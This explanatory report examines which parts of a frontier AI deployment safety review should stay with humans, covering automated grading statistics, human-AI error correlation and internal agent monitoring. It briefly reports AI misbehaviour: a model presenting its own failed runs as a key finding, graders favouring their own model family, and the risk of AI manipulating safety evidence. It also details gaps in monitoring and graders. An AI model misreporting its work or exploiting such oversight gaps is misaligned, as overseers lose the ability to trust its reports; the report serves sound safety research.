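# Which parts of a deployment safety review should stay with human judges

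## What a deployment safety review consists of, and how much of it AI already does

In a deployment safety review, an AI developer decides whether a model may be used, either by the public or only within the company. The review covers every step from choosing what to test for to approving the release, as well as any later change to that decision. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first rules for these reviews in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has comparable rules, and laws in California and the European Union now require the largest developers to document how they assess catastrophic risks.

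AI systems now do much of the work in deployment safety reviews. They write test material, run the tests, score the results and summarise them. Under some proposals, they would also judge the whole case for releasing a model. Whether people should keep any part of the review depends on what they add. The usual reasons for keeping people involved are that they may notice a failure nobody thought to specify, they may resist manipulation by the model under test, questions of value belong to them, and somebody has to answer for the result. These reasons apply more strongly to some parts of a review than to others, so this section first describes the parts.

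### From a trained model to a released one

A review has eight elements. OpenAI's Astra model is a good example to follow through them because the company has published both the rules it applies and its verdict on the model's most dangerous ability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company therefore faces the question of deployment twice, since staff may use a model before customers do.

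Before anyone can test a model, somebody has to decide what would count as serious harm, a step called *naming the harms*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, lists cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control over a model. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident in which the model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Cyber offence was the category that came to matter for Astra.

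*Building and running tests* comes next. OpenAI runs a suite of evaluations on each covered model to check whether it reaches performance levels, set in advance, that indicate it may have reached a higher tier of risk. An early assessment of Astra suggested that it might reach the top cyber level, so OpenAI ran more evaluations.

*Grading outputs* means scoring what the model produces in each test. This can be simple in a cyber test, because an exploit either gets into the target system or doesn't. Biology tests are harder to grade. OpenAI's middle tier for biological risk depends on whether a model gives a novice the kind of accurate, detailed help a specialist would give, so a grader has to be able to recognise such help.

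*Interpreting results* means deciding what the scores show. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools and prompting may draw out more later. In its view, some proxy test results can help rule out a dangerous capability, but reaching the proxy level does not prove that the model has the capability.

The next step, *combining the evidence*, turns the findings into one verdict. OpenAI describes this as a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which includes expert red-teaming (skilled people trying to make the model do harm) and tests by outside organisations. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra meets its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, a designation no earlier OpenAI model had received. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected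 systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out the same kind of combination at greater length. Its case about misaligned models rests on eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that its threat modelling is sufficient, followed by an overall assessment of risk. Readers can dispute this case claim by claim, which is harder with a verdict that the developer describes only as holistic.

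Astra's Critical designation meant that it could be released only after stronger safeguards were in place and somebody had judged the remaining danger tolerable. This judgment is *setting the acceptable risk*. OpenAI weighs the scale and probability of the remaining harm and adds a safety margin. For example, it has treated models as crossing a threshold because it could not rule out that they had. The framework contains no general figure for how much remaining risk is acceptable.

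*Authorising release* means giving permission to deploy the model. For a model such as Astra, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company documents why it considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning.

Those conditions matter for the last element, *reopening the decision afterwards*. OpenAI commits to reassessing a model covered by the European rules when it has reasonable grounds to think that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been materially weakened. This could happen if further training changes the model's abilities, a new integration raises the danger, or a serious incident occurs. Every six months, the company also considers whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It exempts itself from that update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, which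 could happen often on a fast release schedule.

In practice the order is looser. Astra's reviewers went back from interpreting to testing before they reached a verdict. Part of the review is also starting to happen before training ends. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September 2026, argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards.

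### Who holds the formal decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December. Under the policy, the company's subject experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which colleagues then check for weak methods and gaps in the analysis. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any deployment that follows from it. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside ordinary management that helps oversee the company.

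When a major part of Anthropic's case for going ahead is that a model adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose, the report needs approval from the board and the Trust as well as the two officers. This adds a check on the argument most open to abuse, since every developer in a race can cite the others' models.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each model, so some decisions fall between reports. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than its predecessors. In the next Risk Report, it must consider whether certain internal deployments made since the last one still seem reasonable. It must commission outside reviewers if the Trust asks, or if a report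 covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. These reviewers publish their disagreements but cannot stop a release.

OpenAI spreads the work across more bodies. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a comparison of the companies' policies, its Safety Advisory Group evaluates models under the Preparedness Framework and reports to the company's leadership and the Safety and Security Committee. The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for severe risks. The committee is part of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which describes the committee's responsibility as governance over safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, including the commercial company. Zico Kolter chairs the committee, and Paul Christiano, who has evaluated frontier models for the US government, joined it in 2026.

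A dispute arose in the summer over who prepares the evidence for those bodies. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, saying that its leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both accounts agree that responsibility is divided by subject. Constantin concluded that no single team now has an overall view of the risks, whereas by OpenAI's account one executive oversees all three areas. The disagreement is about combining the evidence, a part of the review that a company can easily leave unassigned.

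People with this kind of formal authority can still pause releases. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced at the end of November 2026 that the company had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

### How much AI already does

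The fullest public account of automation inside the companies is *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026). They work at Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, and they wrote to alarm policymakers, but their figures come largely from what the developers have published. They divide research work into execution, review and decisions, and find that AI has advanced furthest in execution and least in decisions. The eight elements of a safety review show much the same pattern.

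Testing is already heavily automated. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI agents generate the data and simulated environments that developers use to test other models. Automated red-teaming, in which AI models search for inputs that make a model misbehave, has advanced especially fast. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of having an internal method that would find ways around its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such finds. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* recorded the goal as complete on 6 October, almost three months early, after the company compared its automated system with bounties it had run on its biological-weapons safeguards between April and September. OpenAI still uses human expert red-teaming as part of the evidence for validating automated results.

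Automated graders now do most of the grading too, largely because a test suite can produce far more text than staff can read. These graders are AI models that score another model's output against written criteria. Neither company's framework states what share of the output a person reads. AI agents also summarise, filter and analyse evaluation findings, so the people who interpret the results often start from material that a model has selected.

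AI has so far acted mainly as a critic when the evidence is combined. Anthropic's experts draft the Risk Report, and the August edition follows the company's overall assessment with a section titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment". In that section, Claude is an AI reviewer, a system that criticises a safety argument instead of scoring single outputs. Anthropic also recommends that, once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, developers carefully analyse whether AI systems have manipulated the key evidence.

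People still name the harms, set the acceptable risk and authorise release. Pistillo and colleagues found that humans continue to set the higher-level direction of research, and that chief executives, chief scientists, scaling officers and safety committees still make the consequential go/no-go decisions. In their executive summary, they go further and take Claude "leading" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February 2026, as evidence that companies are increasingly handing safety assessments and deployment decisions to AI too. The figure doesn't support that conclusion, because it covers research and development in general, and "leads" describes work in which the AI completes most of a task from a broad request while people supervise, correct and approve. It does show how quickly the share grew, since six months is the longest gap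 that Anthropic's policy allows between Risk Reports. Anthropic is considering a rule that people must approve certain decisions, but it has not named which decisions it would refuse to delegate.

The most extreme figures are for companies' monitoring of their own AI agents. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. Other AI models monitor them and flag roughly 100,000 transcripts, or records of an agent's work, each week. People read about 50 of those. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, from which Pistillo and colleagues estimate a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People therefore read about one transcript in every one to two million. Pistillo and colleagues also read OpenAI's disclosures as showing that between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent of its internal coding sessions went on to further review.

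These figures cover the monitoring of agents already at work inside the companies, not what people read before a release, and the Anthropic numbers cover only its most-used internal platform. AI systems filter and summarise the flagged transcripts before a person sees any, so the 50 are a selection, and 50 well-chosen transcripts could be more useful than 5,000 random ones. The small share that people read therefore does not prove that the reading is poor, but outsiders cannot tell how well chosen the transcripts are. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate the summarising and human-review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

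Monitoring supplies much of the evidence for reopening a decision, which is one element of a safety review. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to look three minutes later. The run stopped two and a half hours after that, so most of the delay came after a person was involved.

### Doing, checking, deciding and answering

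A person can have any of four jobs in an element of a review: doing the work, checking work that someone or something else has done, deciding what follows from it, or answering for the outcome. Calling an element "automated" or "human" doesn't specify which job is meant. The jobs are fairly distinct in Anthropic's Risk Report. Experts write the report, colleagues and Claude criticise it, and two officers decide. Those officers must then account to the board and the Trust for what they did. Legal responsibility falls on companies as well as individuals. OpenAI, for example, assigns compliance with the Californian statute to one corporate entity and compliance with the European code to another.

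AI can take over one of these jobs without taking over the others. In agent monitoring, it now does almost all the checking, while people still decide whether to intervene. An element of the review counts as human-held here only if its outcome depends on a person's own judgement, so a person's signature is little evidence that it is. For example, an executive might approve a release because an AI recommended it, based on AI summaries of tests that AI graded. The executive has formally made the decision and is accountable for it. But if the executive would have signed the opposite recommendation just as readily, the outcome did not depend on the executive's judgement. Pistillo and colleagues suggest measuring this by slipping deliberately flawed proposals to the people who approve them and counting how many they override.

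Conversely, an expert who reads a few transcripts, sees something wrong and changes the verdict has held that element, even if machines did nearly all the reading.

### Performance and standing

Suppose an AI reviewer became at least as good as the best available person at every part of a review, and no person ever caught a mistake it missed. Some reasons for keeping human reviewers would disappear, but others would be unaffected.

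The reasons that disappear are performance reasons. They rest on the claim that people judge better than machines or that people make different mistakes, and the second claim can be true even when the first is false. Suppose an automated grader misses 10 of every 100 dangerous outputs and a human reader working alone misses 40. If their mistakes are independent and a warning from either is enough, together they miss only 4, since 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04. If the human misses everything the grader misses, the pair still miss 10 and the human has added nothing. How much the human adds therefore depends on how correlated their errors are, meaning how much more often they miss the same outputs than chance would predict.

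The same arithmetic shows how a performance reason for human review weakens as the grader improves. If the grader misses only 1 output in 100, and the human's errors are still independent of the grader's, the human's contribution falls from 6 extra catches to 0.6. The human still takes as much time and raises as many false alarms. Noticing unspecified failures and resisting manipulation are both performance reasons. They can stop applying to one element of the review while still applying to another, and they can apply again later, for instance when a new model learns to deceive a grader that had been reliable against the old one.

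Standing reasons depend on who is entitled to decide. Even a perfect estimate of the chance that a model will contribute to an incident with more than 50 deaths would not settle whether the people exposed to that chance should have to bear it for the sake of the model's benefits. Anthropic's Risk Reports must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Better forecasts improve that explanation, but they don't determine whose view of the benefits should prevail. Similarly, someone who acts on advice must still explain and answer for the result, however accurate the adviser is.

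If standing is what matters, a chief executive's claim under present arrangements to set the acceptable risk for everyone else looks weak. Anthropic partly concedes this, writing that the best way to put its industry-wide recommendations into practice is probably for third parties to determine which developers' safety arguments are adequate. People with standing can also transfer it to others. They regularly hand decisions to experts, often because the experts are accurate, and a legitimate authority might one day hand some safety review decisions to an AI for the same reason. Accuracy would be a reason for the transfer, but somebody with standing would still have to make it. Standing is worth little without competence, because a board that cannot follow the safety case has the right to refuse a release but no good way of knowing when to do so.

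The two kinds of reason, performance and standing, matter to different degrees in different parts of a review. Running tests and grading outputs raise almost entirely questions of performance. Interpreting and combining the evidence are also mostly questions of performance, until they require a judgement about how much doubt is tolerable. Setting the acceptable risk and authorising release depend heavily on standing. Naming the harms and reopening a decision involve both. Spotting an overlooked danger takes skill, and a machine may become better at it than any person, but deciding that the danger counts, or that it now outweighs the case for a release already made, takes authority.

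## When an automated grade can be trusted

Whether people should keep grading outputs depends mostly on how well automated graders perform. Developers measure this by comparing a grader's verdicts with those of human experts. But when dangerous outputs are rare, a grader can agree with the experts 99% of the time and still miss most of the dangerous ones.

### From transcript to score

Somebody first writes a rubric, which lists the criteria and describes what earns each score. *aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) uses one for chatbots that talk to people in distress. It has six criteria, including empathy, the safety of any advice and crisis handling, each scored from 0 to 5. A separate yes-or-no flag marks conversations in which a person should step in.

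The rubric, the transcript and instructions on the answer's format then go into a prompt. The grader scores each criterion, and ordinary code combines the scores into one figure for each transcript, then averages these figures for the model under test. Crisis handling makes up 30 per cent of Keeman and Keeman's composite score. A chatbot that scored zero for crises and full marks for everything else would still get 3.5 out of 5, so a safety review needs the separate scores as well as the total.

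The rubric can also leave something out. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI scribe whose note of a medical visit omits that the patient should seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the rubric has no item for follow-up instructions, the note passes. Adding the item may not be enough. Across eight designs, graders could barely tell an intact note from the same note with a fact removed, although they detected added or altered facts well. They improved somewhat when they had to check each fact in the visit against the note, one at a time.

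Small changes to a grader's prompt can also change its results. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of three commercial scribes in which changing only the grader's instruction raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3 to 79.0 per cent. A validation result therefore applies only to the model, prompt and rubric tested, and the developer would need to validate the grader again if the vendor updated the model.

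### Checking a grader against people

To validate a grader, a developer asks experts to label a sample of transcripts with the same rubric, without seeing the grader's scores, and counts where the experts and the grader differ. This gives three measures. *Sensitivity* is the share of real failures that the grader flags. *Specificity* is the share of harmless transcripts that it passes. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are real failures, and it depends on how common failures are as well as on the grader.

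Suppose a test produces 10,000 transcripts, 10 of which contain a real failure, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent.

| | Real failure | No failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 100 | 109 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,890 | 9,891 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The grader catches nine of the ten failures and raises about 100 false alarms, because 1 per cent of 9,990 is 99.9. A person who reads all of the roughly 109 flagged transcripts finds a real failure in about one of every twelve, a precision of about 8 per cent. That is still far better than reading all 10,000. Higher sensitivity would hardly change the number of flags, but a specificity of 99.9 per cent would cut the false alarms to about 10 and make nearly half of the flags real.

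Raw agreement is a poor guide here. This grader agrees with the correct labels on 98.99 per cent of transcripts, but a grader that passed everything would agree on 99.9 per cent. Statisticians therefore use chance-corrected agreement. The common version for two raters, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if both raters handed out their labels at random in the same proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha does the same job for several raters and for graded scales. The grader that passes everything gets a kappa of 0, as it should. The grader in the example gets only 0.15, although it catches nine failures in ten, because its false alarms swamp its hits. So kappa exposes a useless grader but can also undersell a useful one, and a reviewer needs the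 four counts in the table to know how many failures got through.

Abou Mrad and colleagues make the same point with two imaginary graders that each agree with clinicians on 95 of 100 notes. One misses all five unsafe notes, while the other catches all five but raises five false alarms. They also report a real evaluation of a system that advises paediatricians. The graders agreed with physicians when rating safety on a graded scale, but when they had to choose pass or fail, they passed 89 to 100 per cent of the answers physicians had rated unsafe.

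Reviewers who read only the flagged transcripts will miss the tenth failure in the example, which is among the 9,891 unflagged ones. A random sample of 300 unflagged transcripts has only a 3 per cent chance of including that failure, but it can show whether failures are common among them. If 1 per cent of the unflagged transcripts were failures, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. A reviewer who finds none can therefore be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate among the unflagged transcripts is no higher than roughly 1 per cent.

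This limit still allows for about 99 missed failures, which is 1 per cent of 9,891. If the grader had caught 9 failures and missed 99, its sensitivity would be 8 per cent, so the clean sample can't rule out a grader that misses almost everything. With 3,000 clean transcripts the limit falls to about 0.1 per cent, or ten missed failures, but sensitivity could still be as low as about 47 per cent. At the pace of Anthropic's agent monitoring, where people read about 50 transcripts a week, even 300 would take six weeks.

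Developers can measure sensitivity with less work by planting known failures. If a grader catches 90 of 100 planted failures, its true sensitivity to failures of that kind probably lies between about 83 and 94 per cent. This estimate doesn't cover kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant, so a developer needs both methods and should report their results separately.

Reading what a grader has passed can be informative when faults are common. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, had an AI critic vet thousands of exam questions and then asked people to check a sample drawn from 200 scientific events. People judged 86 to 97 per cent of the questions the critic had kept to be sound, depending on the format. That fault rate is acceptable for a set of exam questions but not for a filter for dangerous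 outputs.

### Crisp and fuzzy parts of a review

All of this assumes that experts can say which transcripts are failures. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, calls a task *crisp* if it has clear criteria that experts agree on, and *fuzzy* if it doesn't. A crisp task, such as breaking into a well-protected computer system, can still be very hard.

Most elements of a deployment safety review contain some of each.

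| Review element | Crisp part | Fuzzy part |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the harms | Whether the list covers what the law requires | Whether it leaves out a serious danger |
| Building and running tests | Whether the test runs and records results correctly | Whether it measures the ability that matters |
| Grading outputs | Whether an exploit worked | Whether a reply manipulates its reader |
| Interpreting results | Whether a difference is larger than sampling error | Whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test |
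| Combining the evidence | Whether every claim has a test behind it | How much weight each finding deserves |
| Setting the acceptable risk | Whether an estimate exceeds a limit already set | Where the limit should be |
| Authorising release | Whether the required safeguards and approvals are in place | Whether to go ahead on mixed evidence |
| Reopening the decision | Whether an incident or further training has occurred | Whether it seriously weakens the original case |

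Running tests is the crispest part of the review, and setting the acceptable risk is the fuzziest. Grading covers most of the scale, since the same review may grade a cyber exploit, a biology answer and a persuasive conversation. Naming the harms, interpreting results and combining the evidence are mainly fuzzy. The last two elements in the table have crisp triggers but fuzzy decisions.

How likely a model is to cause serious harm becomes clear too late to be useful. Wu and colleagues tested six AI models on a similar question, whether a given scientific advance would happen by a certain date. GPT-5.4, the newest of the six, picked the right technical route from four options 79 per cent of the time, but its forecasts of whether the advance would happen were right 49 per cent of the time, about the same as chance. Current models may do better, but a convincing explanation of how a harm could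 happen does not show that a model can estimate how likely that harm is.

### How graders compare with experts

In Keeman and Keeman's study, automated graders agreed more on a clear criterion than on a vague one within the same task. Small or mid-sized models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google graded the same 3,000 chatbot messages with an identical prompt. The three graders agreed well on the yes-or-no crisis flag, with an alpha of 0.80. Alpha was 0.24 on empathy, where the rubric required graders to tell real attunement from hollow validation.

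High agreement between automated graders can be misleading. The graders' agreement on consistency of tone was 0.81, but mainly because they gave nearly every message a 4 or a 5. They differed sharply on crisis handling, where Google's Gemini marked 9.7 per cent of the relevant replies as failures and Anthropic's Claude marked 30.8 per cent. Gemini also scored replies from its own model family almost a full point higher than the other two graders did. Averaging the three graders' scores would carry this leniency into the final score.

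Keeman and Keeman then trained a small open model to follow a psychologist's corrections, and it caught 92 per cent of the crises. The study is better evidence of where graders disagree than of which one is right, because the researchers built the grader they recommend and took their standard from one psychologist, who helped design the rubric.

Automated graders do best where experts have turned their judgement into explicit rules. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI does this. Senior practitioners explain their ratings of particular AI answers in long interviews. Staff turn the recurring reasons into written standards, which other experts use to label a set of answers. Engineers then adjust the grader until it agrees with the labels as closely as people agree with each other, or until its agreement stops improving.

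Goldfarb and colleagues tried the method on AI answers about the news. Two experts judging the quality of sources agreed with an alpha of 0.83 on one measure and 0.69 on another. Against the experts' consensus, the grader's F1 scores were 0.81 and 0.97. F1 is an average of precision and sensitivity that is low if either is low. On political neutrality, which sounds fuzzy, the experts' alpha was 0.72 and the grader's F1 was 0.86. Alpha and F1 are different scales, so these figures cannot prove that the grader matches a single expert, and Forum AI has an interest in the result. But a frontier model without the experts' standards did much worse on every measure of source quality, and rewriting its prompt did not close the gap. So some judgements that look fuzzy depend on standards that nobody has yet written down.

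Training on past decisions can achieve something similar without written standards. Language models trained on years of journals' publication decisions sorted management research pitches by quality more accurately than panels of editors did. Frontier models without this training barely did better than guessing on the same test.

AI systems can also beat experts at safety research when they have a score to improve. AI agents at Anthropic worked on ten measurable alignment failures, such as deception, and their best methods outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. The agents could use benchmarks to tell whether they were improving, but someone interpreting an unexpected result has no such measure.

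In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six models on this kind of work by giving them 11 tasks from its own jobs, including designing research and writing short reports (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had roughly the information a new employee would have, one attempt per task and no help. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models met 65 per cent of the standards that Epoch applies to its staff. They did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended work.

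One of the errors could easily occur in a safety review. GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low in a pilot experiment on other models, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In a review, the same mistake would make a dangerous model look less capable than it is. On the other hand, Epoch dropped one charting task from the study because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and it now partly automates that step.

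Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard. Hand grading picked up a large difference that the automatically scored tests had missed. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level in analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, though, models struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference resembles Gemini's leniency towards its own family, and it matters for any developer that uses one of its models to grade another. A few tasks from one organisation are a small sample, but they are closer to interpreting results than most benchmarks are.

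*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) is the most direct test of judgement about safety work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers per proposal, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. For each of the remaining 92 pairs, a model had to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred.

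The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly in 60 per cent of the 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would manage 77 per cent. A model that guesses would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent on that many pairs, and the other 18 models all did. One high score among 19 models could be luck. But Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 per cent as it did more reasoning, and it improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

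Newer models did no better. Claude Opus 5, for example, came out after Fable 5 and still scored within the range expected from guessing. Models improved quickly over the same months on tasks with clear right answers, so there is little reason to assume that their judgement of safety work will improve as fast as their coding.

Part of the gap may come from how Baig and colleagues posed the question. Swapping the order of two proposals moved some models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the opening prompt, against the rubric's instructions. On the 18 pairs that shared a prompt, hiding the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points. A developer could fix such problems without a better model. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* added that neither side had much chance to think, since the researchers spent only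 about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 could not search the web. Choosing between research plans is also only a rough stand-in for weighing the evidence on a finished model.

### When the experts disagree

Every figure so far treats the labels as correct, but labels contain mistakes. When failures are rare, even careful labellers can make a good grader appear inaccurate. In the earlier example of 10,000 transcripts with 10 real failures, suppose the human labellers catch all ten but wrongly mark 1 per cent of the harmless transcripts as failures. They will then report about 110 failures. A perfect grader would flag only the ten real ones, so its sensitivity measured against those labels would be 9 per cent.

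Answer keys have the same problem. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found wrong answers in the key for 6.5 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark. It also reports that in late 2023 specialists with doctorates scored 65 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions, while the best model scored 39 per cent, and that models overtook the specialists within about a year. A grader that is more accurate in biology than its labellers will lose marks in validation for correct answers.

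When the grader and the labeller disagree, another expert usually adjudicates. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend also reviewing a random sample of the cases where the two agree, because both may have made the same mistake.

Adjudication works when there is a fact to settle, such as whether the scribe's note kept the emergency instruction. But clinicians can reasonably disagree about whether a note is complete enough. In an audit of 124 urology consultations, three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts, and their agreement about which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful was only slight to fair. The auditor's measured accuracy depended on which urologist's judgments were used as the standard.

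Safety researchers do no better. Before discussion, Baig and colleagues' raters agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time across the full range of proposals. The estimate of 77 per cent for human researchers comes from pairs selected because somebody saw a large difference and felt sure of it. This low agreement on the full range weakens any claim that people can judge proposals reliably and machines can't.

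The recorded discussions show why the raters differed. About a third of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text or ignorance of earlier work, which a careful second reader can fix, and that reader could be a machine. Another 23 per cent came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21 per cent, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. Further evidence might settle the disputes about facts, but not how much novelty should count.

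Experience does not necessarily make an expert's judgement reliable either. Goldfarb and colleagues draw on a finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein that expert intuition is trustworthy when the subject has stable regularities and the expert has learned them through long practice with feedback. A cyber specialist who grades exploits gets such feedback daily, but someone estimating the chance that a new model will contribute to a catastrophe gets almost none, because catastrophes are rare and each model differs from the last. Human judgement is therefore least reliable as a standard for the overall safety assessment, which is also where automated graders are hardest to validate.

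One way around the problem is to use outcomes instead of opinions. *TastyBench*, a 2025 test of research judgement, ranked 38 papers by citations per month after publication. Citations are easy to count, but they measure popularity as well as quality. For a deployment decision, the natural outcome to measure would be harm after release, which the review exists to prevent.

When the standard remains in dispute, a developer can still check whether a grader's verdicts fall within the range of the experts' own, but it can't show whether the grader or the experts are more accurate. The developer can, however, decide openly whose judgement the grader should copy. Forum AI refers the hardest disagreements to a larger group of experts and, if they remain divided, takes a majority vote. This produces a single label but discards the minority's view. If one expert in four considers a type of answer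 dangerous, a grader built on majority labels will pass every answer of that type, and its scores won't show that anyone objected. Keeping the individual ratings alongside the consensus would let a reviewer find and read those cases.

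## What a human adds to an AI reviewer, and how automation bias removes it

Using both an AI grader and a human expert may catch more dangerous outputs than using either alone, even when nobody can show which is more accurate. This works only if the two make different mistakes. People and AI models often do when they work separately, but people who see a model's answer first tend to repeat its errors.

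### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share p of the dangerous outputs. If their misses are independent, both miss a share p². If they tend to miss the same outputs, the share is

p² + φp(1 − p),

where φ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when the reviewers miss exactly the same outputs. To derive the formula, score each reviewer 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. Each score has a variance of p(1 − p), and multiplying this by the correlation gives the overlap beyond what chance produces. The second reviewer therefore catches a share (1 − p)(1 − φ) of the first one's misses. With p at 10 per cent, the results are:

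| Error correlation φ | Dangerous outputs both miss | First reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.41 | 4.7% | 53% |
| 0.60 | 6.4% | 36% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

The two middle correlations come from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which measured 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between two models from different companies, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. At those correlations, if an AI reviewer misses 10 dangerous outputs in 100, adding a second AI would reduce the misses to 6.4, while adding an equally accurate person would reduce them to 4.7.

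Shi and colleagues measured these correlations on hard questions, where people and models were wrong about a third of the time, and a correlation can't be applied directly to other error rates. If a grader misses 10 per cent of dangerous outputs and a human misses 40 per cent, the correlation (φ) reaches its maximum of about 0.41 when the human misses everything the grader misses. A developer therefore has to count how many dangerous outputs both miss in its own material.

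Other research suggests that AI reviewers are less independent of one another than their number implies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. Using a second grader from another company therefore reduces the self-preference described earlier, but doesn't remove it.

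### People and models on the same questions

Shi and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether people can correct AI reviewers in safety work. They took 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Some asked whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive, and others covered facts, reasoning, bias and the handling of emotional conversations. They chose tasks on which their screening model scored below 70 per cent, because people can add little where a model is nearly always right. They recruited 416 people online, who gave 35,613 judgements, and took the most common answer among three raters as the human answer.

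Without help, the human committees answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly, against 65.3 per cent for Sonnet. The committees were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 per cent of all questions, and the reverse happened on 15.5 per cent. Someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0 per cent. Both were wrong on the remaining 22.0 per cent, but if their errors had been independent, that figure would have been 13 per cent.

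The potential gain varied by subject. People corrected the model relatively often on questions about deceptive AI behaviour, while the model corrected people much more often on questions about bias and fairness. The raters were crowd workers, though, so the results are weak evidence of how often a biologist or a security specialist would correct a model in their own field.

Shi and colleagues then gave raters two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet supplied up to three candidate answers with short reasons, and the rater chose among them. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7 per cent with the candidate answers and 64.5 per cent with the smaller questions.

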